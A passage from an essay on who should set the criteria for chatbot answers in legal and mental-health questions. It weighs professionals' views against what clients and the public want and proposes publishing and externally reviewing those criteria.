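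Even when professionals agree with one another, their clients and the public may want something different. A lawyer might want every answer to recommend seeing a lawyer, which is prudent but also benefits lawyers, while a client might just want to know whether a $900 claim is worth pursuing. In mental health, a clinician may favour an early referral to a crisis line, while the user wants to be heard first and may leave if the chatbot keeps repeating a phone number. The public has an interest both in preventing deaths and in protecting the privacy of conversations. Courts may settle some of these conflicts, since several mental health cases involving ChatGPT are now before a court in California.

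Experts should have the final say on facts, such as whether a dose is dangerous, but they have no special authority over how much risk or inconvenience other people should accept. In the invented invoice example, the finance manager decides how much to accept, and the company bears the loss if she is wrong. A public chatbot has no obvious equivalent to the finance manager, so its developer decides by default, although users bear much of the risk.

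Developers could make these decisions easier to challenge by publishing who wrote the criteria, who paid them, and which cases they disputed. They should do this for the criteria used in training as well as those in public tests. Some criteria would have to stay private because they concern weapons or because users could exploit them, but an outside body could still inspect those. That body should include members of the profession and some of the people affected by the model's answers, such as patients and clients.
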